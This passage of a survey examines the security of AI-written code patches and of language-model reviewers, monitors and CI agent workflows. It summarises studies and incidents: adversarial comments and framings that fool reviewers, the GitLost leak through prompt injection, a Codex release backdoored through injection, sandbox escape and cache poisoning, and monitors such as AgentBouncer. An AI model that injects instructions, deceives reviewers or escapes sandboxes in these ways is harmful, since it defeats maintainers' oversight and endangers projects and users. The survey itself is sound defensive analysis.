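*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides such statements for 500 real GitHub issues in Python projects. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a graph. The issue's formal specification requires the plotted area to contain every point and to touch the outermost point on each side. Each issue also has a repair that provably meets its specification. To remain manageable, the proofs cover only the changed code and use *axioms*, which are assumptions about the existing functions that this code calls.

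The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.8. Without a specification, its patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. Only 58.2% passed a stricter audit, which searched for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the known correct one. Some of the differences may have been harmless.

Giving the model a correct specification and a verifier raised the share that passed the hidden tests to about 95%. Asking it to write its own specification did not help, and the share stayed between 84% and 86%. In a separate test, only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

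These mistakes were unintentional, but if the quarantined model writes the specification, an attacker who controls the model can choose one that the hostile patch satisfies. The maintainers therefore have to write the specification themselves or check it as carefully as they would check the code. The correct specifications in *SWE-Proof* do not remove this work, because the system that produced them had access to the known repair, and a new bug has no known repair yet.

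Proofs are therefore more practical for rules that stay the same from one patch to the next. The maintainers can write the folder rule once, before any stranger files an issue, and require a proof that every change to the download module follows it. They would have to write a new full specification for each repair, and they would lack the same information as a reviewer who cannot trust the bug report.

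Philipp's project shows that proofs can miss a bug when nobody has stated the property it violates. The tool proved 49,280 facts about the agents' code, most of them ruling out errors such as reading outside a buffer. In the code for the SSH protocol, an agent had swapped two inputs when calculating the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had stated the correct order as a property. The mistake was discovered when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, another implementation of the protocol.

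A proof must also be about the code that will run. In *SWE-Proof*, the verified repair is usually in a different language from the Python patch, and tests and language models check that the two match. A hijacked model could try to pair a proven repair with a hostile patch, and only that weaker check could catch it. It is safer to verify the patched code itself, as Philipp did, or to have an ordinary program generate the patch from the verified version. Even then, the compiler can introduce an error. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) searches for patches that look equivalent in source code but become exploitable when a compiler mistranslates them.

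## How far language-model review of patches can be trusted

A language model can flag the download patch even if nobody has written down the folder rule, because the deleted lines look like a security check. A scanner can flag the patch only if it has a rule for that weakness. Consistent with this, GitHub Copilot's review raised concerns about many patches that CodeQL had passed in the experiment by Przymus and colleagues.

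A reviewing model can fail in two ways. Text in the patch may hijack it, so that it abandons the review and uses its permissions to serve the attacker. Or it may do the review but misjudge the patch, because the attacker misled it or because a weakness in the code was hard to spot. The system's designers can contain most of the damage from a hijacking, but they can't tell from a verdict alone whether it is wrong.

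### Containing a takeover

Many reviewing agents can do more than they need to reach a verdict. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) describes reviewing agents in CI that search the project's files, read its history and look things up on the web. In one project, the reviewer can also post comments through a shell command. If such an agent could run more commands and had access to credentials, a hostile patch could exploit it much as a hostile issue could have exploited Cline's issue sorter.

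A reviewer that has no tools or secrets and returns only a one-word verdict avoids this danger, but it can't run tests to check its suspicions. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) let their reviewers read files, run commands and write tests, but only inside a sealed container that could connect only to the model's provider. An attacker who took over such a reviewer would gain little more than a disposable machine.

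The program that receives the verdict also has to handle answers in the wrong format. Shen and colleagues got 15 of these in 810 reviews and counted none as an acceptance. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that some leading models returned garbled text or refusals when a file contained a thousand or more misleading comments. If a system blocks a patch only after an explicit rejection, an attacker can get a patch accepted by making the reviewer return no usable answer. The safe rule is to reject the patch unless the reviewer returns a well-formed "accept".

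### When a model's approval counts

The damage from a wrong "accept" depends on what the project lets it trigger. Copilot normally leaves its review as a comment, which GitHub does not count towards the approvals a project requires before a merge. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that do count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and any new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

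The path limit lets a project accept Copilot's approval for some files, such as documentation, while still requiring a person's approval for everything under `app/`. It only helps if the maintainers know which files are sensitive. For example, `downloads.py` protects the server's file system, but its name does not make this obvious.

In August 2026, GitHub (2026) also extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's products can therefore both write a patch and review it. If the same model does both, the review has the same drawback as tests written by the patch's author.

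### Comments that claim the code is safe

An attacker might try to sway a reviewer with a comment claiming somebody has already checked the code. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested this on 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability. The versions of each program differed only in their comments. Some had none, some had accurate or neutral ones, and others had comments designed to hide the vulnerability, for example by citing an invented security review. Eight models produced 9,366 evaluations in the main experiment.

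When the code had no comments, the five commercial models detected 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities and the three open ones detected 53% to 72%. Adversarial comments did not change any model's detection rate by a statistically significant amount. The largest drop was about 4 percentage points, and one model improved by 5 points. Thornton also tried more elaborate deceptions on 30 of the programs, and they worked no better.

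This seems to contradict the experiment by Munir and colleagues, in which comments led models to write vulnerable code most of the time. Thornton's explanation is that a comment directly influences code a model has yet to write, whereas a reviewer can compare the comment with existing code.

Thornton also tested four defences on four of the commercial models. The last column shows how many vulnerabilities each defence recovered, out of the 57 missed when adversarial comments were present.

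| Defence | Vulnerabilities detected | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all comments | 93.2% | 17 |
| Review with and without comments, and combine the findings | 96.1% | 20 |
| Give the model the findings of a static-analysis tool | 96.9% | 27 |
| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 0 |

A sentence in the prompt telling the model to treat all comments as untrusted also helped. It reduced the misses caused by adversarial comments from 14 to four, counting only vulnerabilities that the models found in the bare code.

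The 96.9% result with static-analysis hints is probably optimistic. Thornton had confirmed in advance that static analysis could detect every vulnerability in the set, so the hints could point the model to the answer and leave it only to check it. When a scanner finds nothing, as CodeQL did with the patches from misleading bug reports, there are no hints to give the model. The scoring may also have raised the result, because an answer counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the vulnerability, and the hint could supply that keyword.

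The experiment was also easier than reviewing real patches. Thornton wrote the programs for the test, and most were only 15 to 60 lines long. The comments stayed the same throughout, so no attacker adapted them to a particular reviewer. Whatever the comments said, the models repeatedly missed certain kinds of weakness, such as *race conditions*, in which something changes between a security check and the action it protects. An attacker who can choose the weakness could choose one of these kinds.

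Thornton did not measure false alarms either. A reviewer that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

### Telling vulnerable code from fixed code

Alexopoulos and colleagues (March 2026, later revised) tested both kinds of error. They collected 247 vulnerable files from real projects and 250 files in which the developers had fixed the vulnerability. The median file had 707 lines, and the median fix changed only five. Six models judged all 497 files under five *framings*: one neutral prompt and four that suggested, weakly or strongly, that the file was vulnerable or safe.

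A strong assurance of safety reduced GPT-4o-mini's detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 97.4% to 75.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell least, from 95.7% to 88.8%. Thornton's false assurances had much less effect, perhaps because they were in the code under review, while these were in the prompt alongside the model's instructions. A system that pastes the quarantined model's summary of its patch into the reviewer's prompt would let the attacker put assurances there too.

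The result under neutral framing is more troubling. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files, but it cleared only 12.0% of the fixed ones, so it flagged the other 88.0%. The ratio of these two rates shows how much an alarm tells the maintainers:

P(alarm | vulnerable) / P(alarm | fixed) = 0.957 / 0.880 ≈ 1.09.

An alarm therefore raises the odds that a file is vulnerable by only 9%. Suppose that one patch in 1,000 is hostile and that the model treats patches as it treated these files. The expected number of alarms is

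1 × 0.957 + 999 × 0.880 ≈ 880.

Only about one alarm in 920 would concern a hostile patch, hardly better than picking patches at random. An acceptance would be more informative, lowering the chance that a patch is hostile from about one in 1,000 to one in 2,800. But the project would have to reject 88% of its honest patches to get that benefit.

This calculation makes the model look somewhat worse than it is, because some of the "fixed" files had other bugs. The researchers checked a sample of the alarms on fixed files, and 57.5% of those from Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to a different, real bug. At that rate, about 500 of the 880 alarms would point to a real bug and 370 would be false. However, an old bug elsewhere in the file is no reason to reject a patch. The files were also hundreds of lines long, so a reviewer that judges only the lines a patch changes might raise fewer alarms.

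The researchers also checked whether each alarm on a vulnerable file identified the actual vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5 raised an alarm on 95.7% of these files, but only 54% of its alarms passed this check, so it found the actual vulnerability in about 52% of the files.

### Newer reviewers and ordinary mistakes

Two experiments from November 2026 found far fewer false alarms, although both tested reviewers on ordinary mistakes without an attacker.

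Shen and colleagues tested model review on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django issues. All of them passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people have screened for fairness, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three *effort* settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

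| Model | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

Higher effort improved the reviews, but even the best setting accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without using its reasoning step, and six were wrong. Shen and colleagues estimate that if 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, a review by Opus at high effort raises the share of correct patches from 83.3% to 91.2%, which is a modest improvement for a security gate.

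These labels may be too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, so the reviewers may have been reasonable to accept some of them. The prompt also told the reviewers not to reject a patch over security remarks, so the experiment measures whether they notice faulty behaviour and provides little evidence about whether they would catch planted weaknesses. The researchers have an interest in the outcome because their company's software reviews every change this way, but their results don't make it look good.

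The other experiment, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), had six models judge whether programs were correct. When asked only for a verdict, the models wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct programs. When they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix, this rose to 16.0%. They accepted about 1% of the faulty programs either way. If a gate needs only a verdict, it may therefore be better not to ask for an explanation and a fix as well.

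The next table repeats the calculation for 1,000 patches, one of them hostile. It assumes that each reviewer would handle hostile patches as well as it handled the faulty code in its own experiment.

| Reviewer and material | Bad code flagged | Good code flagged | Alarms per 1,000 patches | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, whole files | 95.7% | 88.0% | 880 | 1 in 920 |
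| Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, Django patches | 55% | 5.7% | 58 | 1 in 106 |
| Six models, verdict only | 99.0% | 10.6% | 107 | 1 in 108 |
| Six models, with explanation and fix | 99.2% | 16.0% | 161 | 1 in 162 |

A team might be able to investigate 58 alarms, but the hostile patch would be among them only about half the time. The assumption is also generous, since even the best model that Trad and colleagues used to judge deliberate attacks was wrong about a quarter of the time. The assumed rate of one hostile patch in 1,000 is probably too high for most projects, since the study of hidden instructions on GitHub found attacks to be far rarer, and when attacks are rarer, a larger share of the alarms are false.

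### Large files

Cloudflare runs small programs called Workers for its customers and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026 its researchers found scripts containing thousands of lines of comments written to tell AI reviewers that the code was harmless. They then added similar comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them in 18,400 calls.

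The most easily misled model detected 90% of the scripts without such comments and 67% of those with 20 comments. A thousand or more comments tended to make some models suspicious. File size had a much larger effect. The models detected nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, in which a few harmful lines sat among large, legitimate libraries.

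Cloudflare also reports that detection fell from 67% without the comments to 53% when they made up less than 1% of a file. But comments make up such a small share mainly in large files, so file size could explain much of the drop. The researchers had to shorten 47 scripts to fit the models' limits, so the models may never have received some of the harmful lines. Every script was malicious, so the experiment could not measure the rate of false alarms.

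An ordinary bug fix is far smaller than any of these scripts, and a limit on patch size would exclude the worst cases. The system should also limit how much surrounding code it gives the reviewer. Including the whole repository as context for a five-line change might recreate the conditions under which the models missed the harmful lines.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Attacks adapted to a particular reviewer work much better than Thornton's fixed comments. Alexopoulos and colleagues eventually got two popular reviewing tools to approve 32 of 33 patches that brought back known vulnerabilities.

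The researchers then withheld the text that came with these patches. When they removed only the pull request's description, the tools stopped approving 16 of the 32. When they also removed the commit message and code comments, the tools rejected 12 of the other 16. The last four had also passed with a neutral description, so misleading text did not explain their approval. One concerned a setup that the project advises against, and the other three passed because of a bug in the reviewing tool. Withholding the text therefore restored detection in every case where the text had caused the failure.

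The test favoured the defender in that each patch undid an earlier security fix, which the reviewer could find in the project's history. If a patch introduced a new weakness, there would be no earlier fix to find. An attacker who knows that the reviewer will not receive any explanation also has a strong incentive to put effort into the code rather than the explanation.

In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested defences against attacks made through the code itself. They started with 33 vulnerable patches that Claude Sonnet 5 had approved in an ordinary review, at a cost of about $12 for the whole set.

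| Defence | Attacks caught, of 33 | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same instructions | 18 | $96 |
| Run static analysis and block approval until the reviewer resolves its findings | 20 | $50 |
| Inspect the whole patch again in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Check that the change removes the cause of the vulnerability | 23 | $52 |
| Run a working exploit supplied in advance | 29 | $73 |

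Better instructions helped more than a better model and cost less. Using the exploit worked best, but a project can't have one for an unknown vulnerability. The project can still write tests for its permanent rules, such as the folder rule.

None of these reviewers rejected a genuine repair in 198 reviews, but the reviews covered only 33 different repairs, each under six settings. With so few repairs, the true rate of false rejections could plausibly be as high as about 9%. The repairs were also the developers' own security fixes, which reviewers may accept more readily than an unusual but legitimate patch.

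### Several reviewers

At least one of the five defences caught each of the 33 attacks, which suggests combining them. If a patch needs the approval of k independent reviewers, and each accepts a hostile patch with probability a and an honest one with probability h, the chances of passing are

aᵏ for a hostile patch and hᵏ for an honest one.

At the rates of Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort (a = 0.45, h = 0.94), using three reviewers instead of one lowers the chance that a hostile patch passes from 45% to about 9%, but raises the share of honest patches rejected from 6% to about 16%.

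But the reviewers are unlikely to be independent. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort, and it never changed its verdict. Three copies of that reviewer would therefore catch little more than one copy would. The coding systems that Bai and colleagues studied shared a model, and they often shared weaknesses too.

Using different models, or at least different instructions, should help more. Four of the defences that Gong and colleagues tested used the same model, yet they caught partly different attacks. But the researchers ran each defence separately and added up the results afterwards. An attacker facing all five together could adapt to the combination, and nobody has tested how well the combination would work against such an attacker.

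### What a quarantined design gets for free

Withholding descriptions and commit messages is awkward for an ordinary pull request, because people use them to understand the change. A quarantined design loses almost nothing by withholding them, because the system needs only the patch. It can delete the quarantined model's explanation and have an ordinary program write a fixed commit message with the issue number.

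This protection disappears if the reviewer reads the issue, which is also a description written by the attacker. Without the issue, though, the reviewer has no specification to check the patch against. A system could use two reviewers and let either one reject the patch. One would see only the code and look for harm, and the other would compare the patch with the issue. A misleading issue could then deceive the second reviewer but not the first.

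A one-word verdict also gives the attacker little to learn from. Gong and colleagues found that attackers who received only the verdict succeeded on 19 of 159 vulnerabilities, compared with 33 when they also received each problem's location and explanation. They recommend withholding these details once a reviewer finds a security problem. An honest contributor would need the details to improve a patch, but here the quarantined model wrote the patch, so the stranger who reported the bug doesn't need them.

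Static-analysis hints add little work if the project already runs a scanner on every patch, whereas additional reviewers and tests add work in any design. The hint should contain only the rule name and line number, because many scanners also quote the code they flag, which could carry the attacker's text into the reviewer's prompt.

### Whether to remove comments

Thornton advises against removing comments before a review, while Cloudflare calls it trivial and highly effective. Their evidence conflicts less than their advice, because Thornton's adversarial comments had hardly any effect, so removing them could not help much. Removing comments raised detection from 94.0% to 96.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 91.9% to 95.9% for GPT-5.2, but lowered it from 92.0% to 91.0% for Perplexity's model and from 93.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek's.

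Thornton concludes that weaker models depend on the context comments provide. The evidence for this is thin, because the comments were false. The 89.0% is what DeepSeek's model scored on code without comments, and the difference between that and its higher score with adversarial comments could be due to chance. The comparison is also rough, because Thornton tested the defences on several kinds of adversarial comment but took the starting figures from only one.

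Cloudflare reports no test of its recommendation. Alexopoulos and colleagues provide better support for removing comments, because their attackers adapted the text to the reviewer. Comments refined against a particular model are more dangerous than Thornton's fixed ones, so removing them could help more.

A project that reviews patches can avoid most of this trade-off. Thornton removed every comment from a program, but a patch system can distinguish the comments a patch adds from those already in the file, so it can delete only the new ones and keep the maintainers' explanations for the reviewer. If a new comment might be useful, the system can run a second review that includes it and reject the patch if either review finds a problem. The comment can then cause an extra rejection, but it cannot reverse a rejection from the first review.

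### The case for replacing human review

Monperrus argues that mandatory human review is no longer worth the time it takes for routine changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and a change often waits more than a day for one. Reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and a study at Microsoft concluded that they rarely catch deep errors in a program's logic. An agent doesn't get tired, and it can consider the whole file, the tests and the project's history together.

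He also thinks that having agents write code and people review it gives only the appearance of safety. Agents produce more code than people can read carefully, so reviewers approve whatever looks plausible and passes the tests. Reviewers do seem overloaded. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

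These are good reasons to doubt human review, but they don't show that a model's approval is enough for a stranger's patch. Monperrus bases his case on how well agents handle ordinary programming and review, and reports no new experiment. He acknowledges that prompt injection has no complete solution and that a model may overlook the mistakes it tends to make itself. He proposes requiring agreement among several different reviewers, using models specialised in security, and training reviewers to answer "I don't know". Requiring agreement depends on the reviewers being independent, which related models may not be.

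Alexopoulos and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about patches from untrusted contributors. They suggest that projects could remove automated security review of these patches from CI, because an approval may create false confidence. Removing it goes too far if the project uses the model only to reject patches, since its approval then doesn't count toward accepting one. They also expect that people would have found their hostile patches suspicious, but they did not test this.

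Human reviewers have a mixed record too. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel, and some got past its reviewers. curl's reviewers missed a replaced letter in a web address. Reviewers may also be more careful in a security study than at the end of a long list of pull requests.

A project must therefore decide which patches a person should read. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes how to require approval from named teams for particular files, such as two approvals from the security team for any change to authentication code. A project could combine this with the path limit on Copilot's approvals, so that a model can approve a correction to the help pages but a maintainer must approve any change to the download module. A maintainer who wrote the folder check knows why it is there, but a reviewing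 model may have only the patch and the stranger's report, which may not explain it.

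## Applying, building and testing the patch

After a maintainer approves a patch, a program has to put it into the repository, and other programs will build it, test it and run it. One deployed system that handles the first step is GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents inside CI. A *workflow* is an automated sequence of *jobs*, each with its own permissions. For example, the maintainers of the download application could write a workflow that starts when somebody files an issue, has an agent fix the bug and proposes the fix as a pull request.

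### From the agent to a draft pull request

The agent runs in a job that can read the repository but cannot change it. GitHub's *Security Architecture* says the agent works inside a container, an isolated environment on the job's machine, and a firewall lets it reach only approved internet addresses. The agent doesn't hold the key to its language model. GitHub explains that a separate program adds the key to each request, so a hijacked agent cannot steal the key, though it can still use the model.

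The agent's work then reaches the repository in four steps, most of which GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes in a version from May 2026:

1. The system exports the agent's commits with `git format-patch`, a Git command that writes each commit's message and diff as text.
2. A detection job has a language model examine the patch for threats.
3. The applier, a separate job with write access, fetches the latest code and applies the patch to a new branch with the command `git am --3way`.
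4. The applier uploads the branch and opens a draft pull request.

The `--3way` option matters when a maintainer has changed `downloads.py` while the agent was working. If the patch no longer fits, Git compares the version the agent started from, the agent's version and the current one. It combines the changes if they don't conflict. If they conflict, the applier falls back to the version the agent started from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. In either case, a maintainer may merge a combination of changes that the agent never tested.

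The applied patch can also differ from the exported one. Git's documentation warns that if a commit message contains text that looks like a diff, Git may apply that text as well. An attacker who controls the commit message could try to use this to add a change that a reviewer of the diff would not expect. A project can prevent this by having an ordinary program write a fixed commit message, and it can also check the patched files.

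By default, a patch may change at most 100 files. The size limit was 1,024 kilobytes in May 2026, but GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*, which covers more recent options, gives 4,096. It also lists a different default export format, the *git bundle*, which preserves merges and each commit's recorded author. The limits keep an agent from overwhelming its reviewers, but even the smaller size limit allows a patch about 2,000 times the size of the example patch.

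The maintainers decide whether pull requests open as drafts, and the agent cannot override their choice. They can also remove the human decision by enabling optional actions, listed in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, that merge a pull request or approve a CI run waiting for permission. Automatic merging is off by default, and the system withholds it when the detection job raises a caution.

### A detector with the same blind spots

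The detection job returns three true-or-false fields, `prompt_injection`, `secret_leak` and `malicious_patch`, along with a list of reasons. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the workflow stops before the applier runs if any field is true. It also stops if the detection job fails, so an attacker can't get a patch past the check by crashing the job. A warning lets the pull request open but adds a review that requests changes.

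The detecting model has no write access. It receives the patch, the agent's other proposed actions and the original prompt, but not the live repository. For the download patch, it could detect that the patch removes the folder check but could not search the rest of the project for another one.

By default, the detecting model is the same as the one that wrote the patch, with different instructions. The instructions probably help, but the chance that a harmful patch gets through is

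P(model writes it) × P(model misses it | model wrote it).

The second factor is the model's miss rate on its own harmful patches. This may be much higher than its miss rate on other code, for the same reason that a model's tests are a weak check on its own patch. A false bug report that persuaded the model to remove the folder check may persuade it again if the review prompt includes the report. An attacker also has to study only one model.

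Maintainers can choose a different model for detection or add other tools, such as a static-analysis scan of the patch. They need to test these additions, because even GitHub's example contains a mistake. It runs Llama Guard, a model that labels text "safe" or "unsafe", and passes the patch if the answer contains "safe". Since "unsafe" also contains "safe", this check would accept both answers.

When the detector issues a warning, the system includes the detector's reason in the review on the pull request. That reason was written by a model that has read the attacker's text, so it could carry an injection to a privileged agent that later reads the discussion, which the three yes-or-no fields could not do.

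### Protected files

The applier also checks the patch against a list of *protected files*. The list includes dependency files, CI settings, agent-instruction files and every top-level folder whose name starts with a dot, since many tools keep their settings in these folders. Maintainers can add a second list of the only files a patch may change, and a patch must then satisfy both lists.

GitHub's documentation gives conflicting accounts of what happens by default when a patch changes a protected file. In the May 2026 version of *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the applier refuses the patch. In the *Frontmatter Reference*, it opens the pull request with a warning at the top and submits a review requesting changes. The text of *Threat Detection* describes a refusal, but its table lists the review as the default. The *Frontmatter Reference* has options that the May version of *Safe Outputs*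 lacks, so the review is probably the current default.

This default is weaker than a refusal. A hostile change to `AGENTS.md` would reach a branch of the project's own repository, and a coding agent started on that branch could load it before a maintainer rejected the pull request. Maintainers can get a refusal by setting the policy to `blocked`.

The example patch would pass all these fixed checks, so only the detecting model or a human reviewer could stop it.

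### A leak through a permitted comment

Separating the agent from write access doesn't control what the agent reads. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that exploited this. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow in which an agent answered issues in a public repository. The agent could post a comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

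Levi filed an issue that looked like an ordinary business request. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. GitHub's safeguards were supposed to prevent this, but Levi got past them by varying the wording. He needed no access to the private repository and no stolen credentials. The workflow allowed the agent to comment, so the post didn't violate its write permissions.

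A workflow that fixes bugs gives an attacker even more places to leak private text, because a hijacked agent could copy it into the patch, the tests or the pull request's description. On a public repository, everyone can read a draft pull request as soon as it opens, so human review before the merge comes too late to prevent a leak. The detection job runs earlier and checks for leaked secrets, but GitHub describes these as things like passwords and access keys, so the job might miss a confidential customer list.

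The safest protection is to give the agent read access only to the repository it has to fix. The October version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) also restricts the flow of private data to public places by default. But it describes this default as applying to private workflows, and the workflow in Levi's attack responded to issues in a public repository, so it is unclear whether the new default would have stopped that attack.

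### Filtering by author

GitHub has also built a filter for what the agent reads, called *integrity filtering*. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by the company's research group, calls it "the dual" of the controls on what an agent can write. The filter gives each issue, comment and piece of code an integrity label, based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it:

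| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users whom the maintainers have blocked |

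The maintainers set a minimum level for each workflow. When the agent requests data from GitHub, an ordinary program removes everything below that level before the agent receives it. The program compares labels and doesn't interpret the text, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording an injection.

This works well for an agent that tidies up existing code, because it doesn't need strangers' comments. It works less well for fixing the download bug. If the stranger who reported the bug has no history on GitHub, the report has the level "none", and an agent that requires "approved" content never receives it. The maintainers then have to lower the minimum or endorse the report.

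Maintainers can endorse a report by adding a label or, if they have enabled this, an emoji reaction such as a thumbs-up. A reaction is convenient, but people also use a thumbs-up to agree with a complaint. A maintainer who has seen the same bug might skim a report and endorse it along with any hidden instructions or false claims it contains. Endorsing the report makes its text available to the agent, whether or not the text is true.

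GitHub gives merged code the highest trust level, so a hostile patch becomes trusted when somebody merges it. A comment that an agent would have ignored in an issue then counts as the most trusted text in the project. Flowsh has the opposite problem, because it keeps the untrusted label on a change after approval. GitHub's choice is more practical, but the filter's later decisions then depend on how well somebody reviewed each merge.

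### When the patch runs

A patch's code runs when somebody builds the project, tests it or starts the application, and sometimes when a developer opens the project. Some coding tools support *hooks*, which are commands that run automatically on certain events. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that hooks often run outside the tool's sandbox, and that a hostile hook in a repository can affect everyone who copies it. This is a good reason for GitHub to protect folders whose names start with a dot.

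Projects had to deal with running strangers' code long before language models wrote patches, because testing a stranger's pull request means running whatever code it contains. In 2021, GitHub Security Lab advised projects to split this work between two jobs. One runs the stranger's code without secrets or write access and saves the results to a file. The other has the privileges needed for tasks such as posting a comment. It reads the results as untrusted data and never runs the stranger's code.

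GitHub enforces part of this separation. Strangers usually send pull requests from a *fork*, their own copy of the repository, and GitHub normally withholds secrets from the CI jobs that test those pull requests. But the applier in GitHub Agentic Workflows normally puts the agent's patch on a branch of the project's own repository. GitHub treats code on such a branch as coming from somebody with write access, so the CI jobs that test it can receive the project's secrets, even though a stranger may in effect have written the patch.

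The default settings avoid this danger because the agent's pull requests don't trigger CI. Maintainers who want test results can supply an extra access token, which the system uses to push an empty commit and start CI. They should first remove the secrets from the test jobs. They can also have the applier push the branch to a separate fork, which the October specification supports. CI should then apply its usual restrictions for forks.

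Leaving CI off altogether is a poor solution. If nobody tests the patch before the merge, its code may run for the first time in the main branch's CI, which often has the project's most powerful credentials.

### Jobs that share a cache

Jobs with different permissions can still affect one another through shared files. A *cache* stores files such as downloaded libraries so that later CI jobs can start faster. If one job reads strangers' text and can write to a cache that the release job uses, an attacker may be able to affect the release without having its credentials. Cline's issue sorter and release job shared a cache in this way.

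OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex, its coding agent. A workflow in the Codex repository used an agent to suggest labels for new issues. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) report that they started with a prompt injection in this workflow, escaped the agent's sandbox and used a poisoned cache to gain control of the pipeline that publishes Codex, a package developers download millions of times a month. Labelling issues seems harmless, so maintainers may not think to check which files such a job shares with a release.

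GitHub's October specification gives each integrity level its own cache for the memory that agents keep between runs, and changing the filter's policy starts a new cache. A less trusted run can read what a more trusted run has saved, but not the reverse. These rules cover only the agents' memory, so maintainers still have to check which jobs share ordinary build caches.

The agent's working folder also needs care, because Git stores settings inside each project, and some of them can make Git contact another repository or start a program. If a hijacked agent changes these settings, a privileged program that later runs Git there could follow them. To reduce this risk, GitHub's system first checks a list of repositories it made before the agent started. If it has to search the folder, it uses a Git command that only reads one setting. An applier that starts from a fresh copy of the repository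 and receives only the patch avoids most of the problem.

### Judging each action as it happens

Hostile code can do harm even on a machine without secrets, for example by attacking other computers. A sandbox with fixed rules can limit this harm, but its designers have to know in advance what the agent will need. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, November 2026) presents a system that decides what to allow while the agent is working.

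AgentBouncer examines *system calls*, the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it needs to open a file, start another program or use the network. It holds each relevant call until it has reached a decision:

1. If the model has already judged the same request during the task, AgentBouncer repeats the decision.
2. Otherwise, it checks a list of 60 rules that allow common requests, such as reading system libraries.
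3. It then checks whether an earlier decision covers the request, for example because the model allowed access to a whole folder.
4. If none of these applies, a language model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary a request seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

A separate program handles web traffic, so the model can read the address and content of a web request. If the model rejects a request, only that request fails, and the agent can continue working.

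Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals, such as stealing a file or deleting system data, with real bug-fixing tasks. They tried each goal by four routes, for a total of 340 attacks. The routes were an injection in the task description, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a poisoned repository. The harmful code in the poisoned repository ran when the agent ran the tests or loaded the project, as code in a hostile patch could. The agent and AgentBouncer both used GPT-5.6 Luna.

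They also tested other defences. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to the agent's commands, Drift compares the commands with a plan, and AgentSentinel monitors programs and stops them after a harmful action.

| Defence | All attacks that succeeded | Poisoned-repository attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 20.0% | 63.5% |
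| Drift | 83.5% | 100% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 42.4% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 7.1% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed rules only | 0% | 0% | 8.2% |

Drift missed every poisoned-repository attack because the command to run the tests looked normal. AgentSentinel could detect the harmful action but often reacted too late. In 24 attacks, the full damage occurred even though AgentSentinel stopped the program.

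AgentBouncer added 47 seconds (79%) and $0.0036 (38%) to an average task. The overhead was this low because the language model made only about eight of the roughly 28,000 decisions per task. Without the rules and stored decisions, judging a task would have cost about $13 and taken 25 hours.

Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Five of the 20 attempts to add hostile code to a shell startup file succeeded. The model's input identified the file the agent was trying to change, but did not include what the agent was writing to it.

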